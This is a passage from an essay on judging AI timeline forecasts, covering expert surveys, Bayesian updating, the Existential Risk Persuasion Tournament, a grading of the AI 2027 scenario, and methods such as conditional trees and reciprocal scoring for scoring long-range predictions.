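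AI researchers have been only slightly able to predict which milestones AI will reach first. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them. They did somewhat better in the 2016 survey. By 2023, AI had reached 45% of the milestones they had given earlier dates and 29% of the others. They were poorly calibrated in both surveys, at least on the milestones that could be graded by 2023.

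A survey result should therefore move a reader only a little. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and thinks researchers would be 1.5 times as likely to name a date as early as 2042 if it will arrive by then than if it won't. (The ratio is illustrative.) The survey result would raise her estimate to 27%. To justify a much larger ratio, she would have to explain why researchers' answers depend so strongly on the true date when their odds change by a factor of five if they are asked about occupations instead of tasks.

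Alexander argues against ignoring the experts altogether. The unreliability of forecasts doesn't show that AGI is further away or closer, though people who hear about it tend to conclude one or the other. A reader who shifts the experts' date to allow for hype or excessive caution replaces hundreds of informed guesses about those biases with one of her own. Alexander concluded that AI able to do anything people can do would probably arrive between 10 and 40 years after 2023. AI Impacts adds that governments rely on some guess about the future whatever they do. These are good reasons to prefer a weak forecast to a private hunch, but they don't justify treating 2042 as more precise than Alexander's thirty-year range.

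Better evidence will come soon. Nine of the 2016 milestones that AI had not reached when Alexander wrote have a median date of 2026, and half of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey have a median date of 2027. Judges who don't know the forecasts could grade both lists against criteria written in advance. AI Impacts could also measure non-response bias directly by taking a small random sample of the people who ignored its invitation and offering them enough money that nearly all reply.

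The most useful test would be to score individual researchers on the milestones and compare their dates for HLMI. If the best forecasters agree with one another about HLMI and disagree with everyone else, a reader would have a reason to follow them. If their dates are as scattered as everyone else's, skill at forecasting milestones is probably little guide to whose HLMI date to trust. About 45 people answered in both 2016 and 2022, too few for a firm conclusion, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide many more.

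## Whether near-term results can test a long-term forecast

Scoring researchers' forecasts of near-term milestones helps a reader choose between their dates for AGI only if they base both kinds of forecast on the same beliefs. Some forecasters expect to learn from the next few years of results who is right about AGI. Others think people can agree about those results and still disagree about AGI until it arrives.

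### What one milestone can show

Suppose a forecaster thinks that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely, and gives these probabilities (all illustrative).

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a certain milestone next year | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| AGI arrives by 2035 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Her forecast for AGI by 2035 is the average of 60% and 10%, which is 35%. She gives the milestone a 75% chance. If AI reaches it, the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 0.45/0.75, or 60%, and her forecast becomes

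0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

If AI misses it, the probability of fast progress falls to 0.05/0.25, or 20%, and her forecast also drops to 20%. A miss moves her forecast three times as far as a success would because she expected a success.

If the milestones are independent once the pace of progress is known, three successes in a row would raise her forecast to 49%, and ten would raise it to 59%. More successes could not raise it above 60%, because the milestones are evidence only about the pace, and she thinks AGI might not arrive by 2035 even if progress is fast.

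A rival might agree with her about the milestone but give AGI by 2035 a 10% chance if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. His forecast of 6% rises to 6.8% after a success and falls to 3.6% after a miss. Both gave the milestone a 75% chance, so they get the same score whatever happens, and the result gives a spectator no reason to prefer either. Their disagreement is about how likely fast progress is to lead to AGI by 2035. A near-term result can test one long-term forecast against another only if the two forecasters gave that result different probabilities.

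Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a real disagreement of this kind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. They disagree crucially about how well test scores measure progress toward AGI. Epoch AI also analyzed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast AI results for 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

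### Predictable updating

As with the hard test in the earlier network, the forecaster's possible future forecasts average out to her present one: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%. The same is true of any evidence e that she might see:

Σ_e P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ_e P(H and e) = P(H).

Exactly one of the possible results will occur, so the probabilities of H being true together with each result add up to the probability of H. If she expected her forecast to average 45% after next year's results, she would already have reason to forecast 45%. The rule assumes that she will update by conditionalisation, so someone who expects hype to distort her judgement next year has no reason to adopt next year's opinion now.

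The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to people who become much more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a company releases a better system. If they had expected better systems, they should have been nearly as worried beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future system will be alarmingly capable, and she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 42%. Carlsmith thinks people often give a much lower number because they can't yet imagine how they would react to seeing such a system.

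He includes himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of about 8% if people did build it. He later realized that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify when faced with such machines, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

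The rule allows a forecaster to predict the direction of her next update, though it is often misread as forbidding this. The forecaster in our example has a 75% chance of moving up, which is consistent with the rule because the less likely move down would be larger. Carlsmith gives the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, where one waterfall in ten is deadly. The passengers' risk of death is 8%. They expect to pass a sign halfway if there is no waterfall, so they will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. They can expect to become more worried even though they will probably survive.

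The rule limits how likely she can think a large increase is. If her probability is p, and she has a chance c of someday reaching x times p, then those futures alone contribute c × xp to the average of her possible future probabilities. This can't exceed p, so c is at most 1/x. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 1% chance must be at least 90% sure that no evidence will ever bring her to 10%, which many skeptics would hesitate to say.

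The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) used the same rule to test whether people change their minds too much. For a Bayesian, the squared changes in a forecast should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of how uncertain she is. In our example the milestone produces an expected squared change of

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0075,

and p(1 − p) falls from 0.2275 to an average of 0.22. It reaches zero when the outcome is known, so the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 35% should total 0.2275 on average over its whole life. Someone who moves up or down by ten points every month passes that total in under two years. One forecaster might do so because the news really was that dramatic, but if most forecasters do, they are probably overreacting. This check doesn't require anyone to wait for AGI. It also can't show that the starting figure of 35% was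 reasonable.

Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. A person who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable may have been wrong last year, and she should say so and change her estimate.

### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to find out whether people with opposing views of the distant future could persuade each other. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part answered questions about threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, along with related shorter-term questions. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For questions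 about the distant future, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| He says so by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
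| He says so by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. Only five AI experts answered the questions about Bostrom, so their answers are weak evidence about AI experts in general.

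The participants were not always consistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 10% chance that it would before 2100. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Hadshar adds that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

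Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior can't disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge between them. The participants didn't share a prior, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

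The forecaster and her rival in the first example also fit that pattern, and neither reasoned badly. The tournament participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If their near-term forecasts were similar, scoring those forecasts could do little to show who was right about the distant future.

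Some participants blamed the format. They debated anonymous teammates through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, according to another comment, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views and therefore harder to persuade.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

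When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
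|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Suppose a reader treats each group as one forecaster and initially trusts them equally. Her probability that Bostrom will say by 2050 that AGI exists is then about 33%, halfway between the superforecasters' forecast and the AI experts'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, which would raise her probability almost to their 46%. But the four results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than most people expected. If she counts them as one surprise, with a ratio of about 2.5, her probability rises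 only to 39%.

Even this smaller update assumes that the experts did better because they understood AI better. They may just have been more optimistic about technology. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

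The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, a reader can't use the near-term scores to decide whose view of existential risk to trust.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything else. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The institute also compared accuracy with estimates of risk, so the result is little evidence of whether good near-term forecasters predict the date of AGI better.

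More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he says it does, the result will favor the AI experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario gives critics more to check than a single date does. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's scenario with events and estimates that, overall, the measures it tracks advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

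| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the group had a fair reason to limit their weight.

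The AI Futures Project converted the grade into dates by dividing the scenario's timeline by 0.65. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and in its scenario AI takes over programming about 21 months later and becomes superintelligent after about 32 months. The division lengthens these intervals to 32 and 49 months, which gives late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

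In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% as its working figure. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the change may come from the method, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the large miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group says doesn't seem to have happened.

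Stretching the whole scenario by one factor assumes that its later events will be delayed in the same proportion as its early ones. The most distinctive claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research so much that progress explodes in 2027. Someone who expected steady growth could have made similar predictions about revenue and computing power in 2025, so success on those measures doesn't favor the scenario over steady growth. Progress was well behind the scenario on the measure closest to its distinctive claim, which is how much AI speeds up research. The group attributes this mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

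### Have detailed models beaten simple rules?

The tournament compared its participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

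The questions favored the algorithms because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI scores over three years, but it can be the better forecast over a few months. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72%. A prediction of no change by mid-2025 would have been off by 2.5 percentage points, while the scenario was off by 10.5.

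On revenue, however, the scenario was more accurate than many people in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, who expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so tripling would have brought it to $16.5 billion. The scenario forecast $18 billion, and the actual figure was $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was also too low, at $16 billion compared with an actual $30.4 billion.

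The same survey's forecasts of test scores a year ahead were much more accurate than the tournament participants' forecasts over about three years. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. However, the forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

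Cotra's model based on biological comparisons shows that a detailed model can get important inputs right and still forecast the wrong date. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she was close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend. But she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% growth by 243. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the date wrong.

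On questions resolved so far, detailed models have not clearly beaten simple rules. Modellers can reply that simple rules work until a trend changes, and that they build detailed models to predict such changes. This reply is reasonable, but it means results to date can't show that the extra detail is worth having.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, provides a different check. Hadshar reports that in October 2022 its median date was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 and October 2032. The eight-year change for the stronger form is a smaller change in probability than it may seem. If the 2022 forecast meant a constant chance per year, it already implied about a one-third chance of strong AGI by October 2032. The new forecast raises that to 50%, so the odds have roughly doubled in four years. A Bayesian who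 starts at one third can have up to a two-thirds chance of later reaching 50%, so a change of this size is not a sign of bad reasoning, but it also doesn't show that the new date is better than the old one.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Most popular forecasting questions have little bearing on the long-term outcomes people care about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that had at least a 10% chance and would greatly change their estimate. The interviewers then asked what would matter next if such an event happened, which produced a branching diagram. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

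Eight superforecasters rated the questions. For each event, they estimated its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. A question scores well if the forecaster expects its answer to change her estimate of extinction risk a lot. A question about an event that would greatly change her estimate still scores badly if she thinks the event almost certainly won't happen.

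In the first example, the forecaster's expected Brier penalty for AGI by 2035 is 0.455 before the milestone result and averages 0.44 afterward. Learning whether AGI will arrive by 2035 would reduce the penalty to zero, so the milestone provides 3.3% of the maximum possible value. Learning for certain whether progress is fast or slow would provide 27%.

McCaslin and colleagues also express their ratings as a percentage of the maximum.

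| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, does AI seriously restrict many people's money, votes or movement? | 3.55% |
| By 2030, does revenue from deep learning reach a certain level? | 1.68% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The best question in the study would resolve "yes" only if a disaster happened, and it would provide only about 6% of what the forecasters would gain from knowing the answer to the extinction question.

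The study had only eight raters, all of them relatively skeptical about the danger. The experts, who were much more worried, preferred questions about what AI can do and whether developers can control it. The two groups may therefore never agree on a single test. The method also took a lot of work, with long interviews and 75 questions to write.

More seriously, the ratings record how people think they would react. Carlsmith's experience suggests that many would react more strongly to the real event. Others might explain it away. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Until then, an organizer can at least check that each person's two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, average to her current estimate.

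### Paying forecasters before anyone knows the answer

Even with good questions, forecasters must wait to learn whether they were right about AGI itself, and few people will work hard today for a prize in 2060. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring as a way around this problem. An organizer puts forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and honest and has seen the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer herself.

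Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers soon became known. Forecasters rewarded by this method were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome. The researchers also had teams of superforecasters use it to estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody could ever observe directly.

The method discourages people from reporting what only they know. Suppose everyone has evidence that justifies a 20% probability of AGI by 2040, and one forecaster has also seen an unpublished result that justifies 60%. She expects the other group's median to be 20%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 60% and none for saying 20%. She will score better by keeping the result to herself, even though it is the most valuable information in the contest.

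Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's views also rewards them for holding typical opinions. In the tournament, the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They may have had better judgement, or they may have assumed that others thought as they did, as people often do, and been right because their views were common. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which fits the second explanation.

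Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen designed a market in 2023 that tries to reward private information as well. Forecasters take turns to revise a shared probability. After each turn the market has some chance of closing, so nobody knows whether she is the last. Everyone except the last few, who receive a flat fee, earns a payment that depends on the final forecast q. If a forecaster changes the probability from p₀ to p, her payment is proportional to

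q × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Suppose a forecaster moves a market's probability from 35% to 50%. If the market closes at 60%, she gains 0.11. If later forecasters move it back to 35% and it closes there, she loses 0.05.

The design relies on the rule behind predictable updating. To maximize her expected payment, an earlier forecaster should state the average value she expects for q, the last forecaster's probability. If the last forecaster is a Bayesian who has learned everything the earlier ones knew and more, that average equals the earlier forecaster's own probability, so her forecast can be scored against q instead of the actual outcome. Someone with an unpublished result has a reason to reveal it, because she expects later forecasters to take it into account.

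She might also be tempted to exaggerate, since the last forecaster will learn partly from her. Srinivasan and colleagues limit this by placing several people with their own information between her and the last forecaster. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

The proof doesn't show that people will be honest. If everyone expects the others to leave the probability at 35%, anyone who changes it loses money, even if she has good reasons. Unlike a market on next year's election, this one has no outside event to correct it. The forecasters could also be honest but share a mistake, such as believing every year that AI is thirty years away. The final forecast would then contain that mistake, and the market would pay them for it each year.
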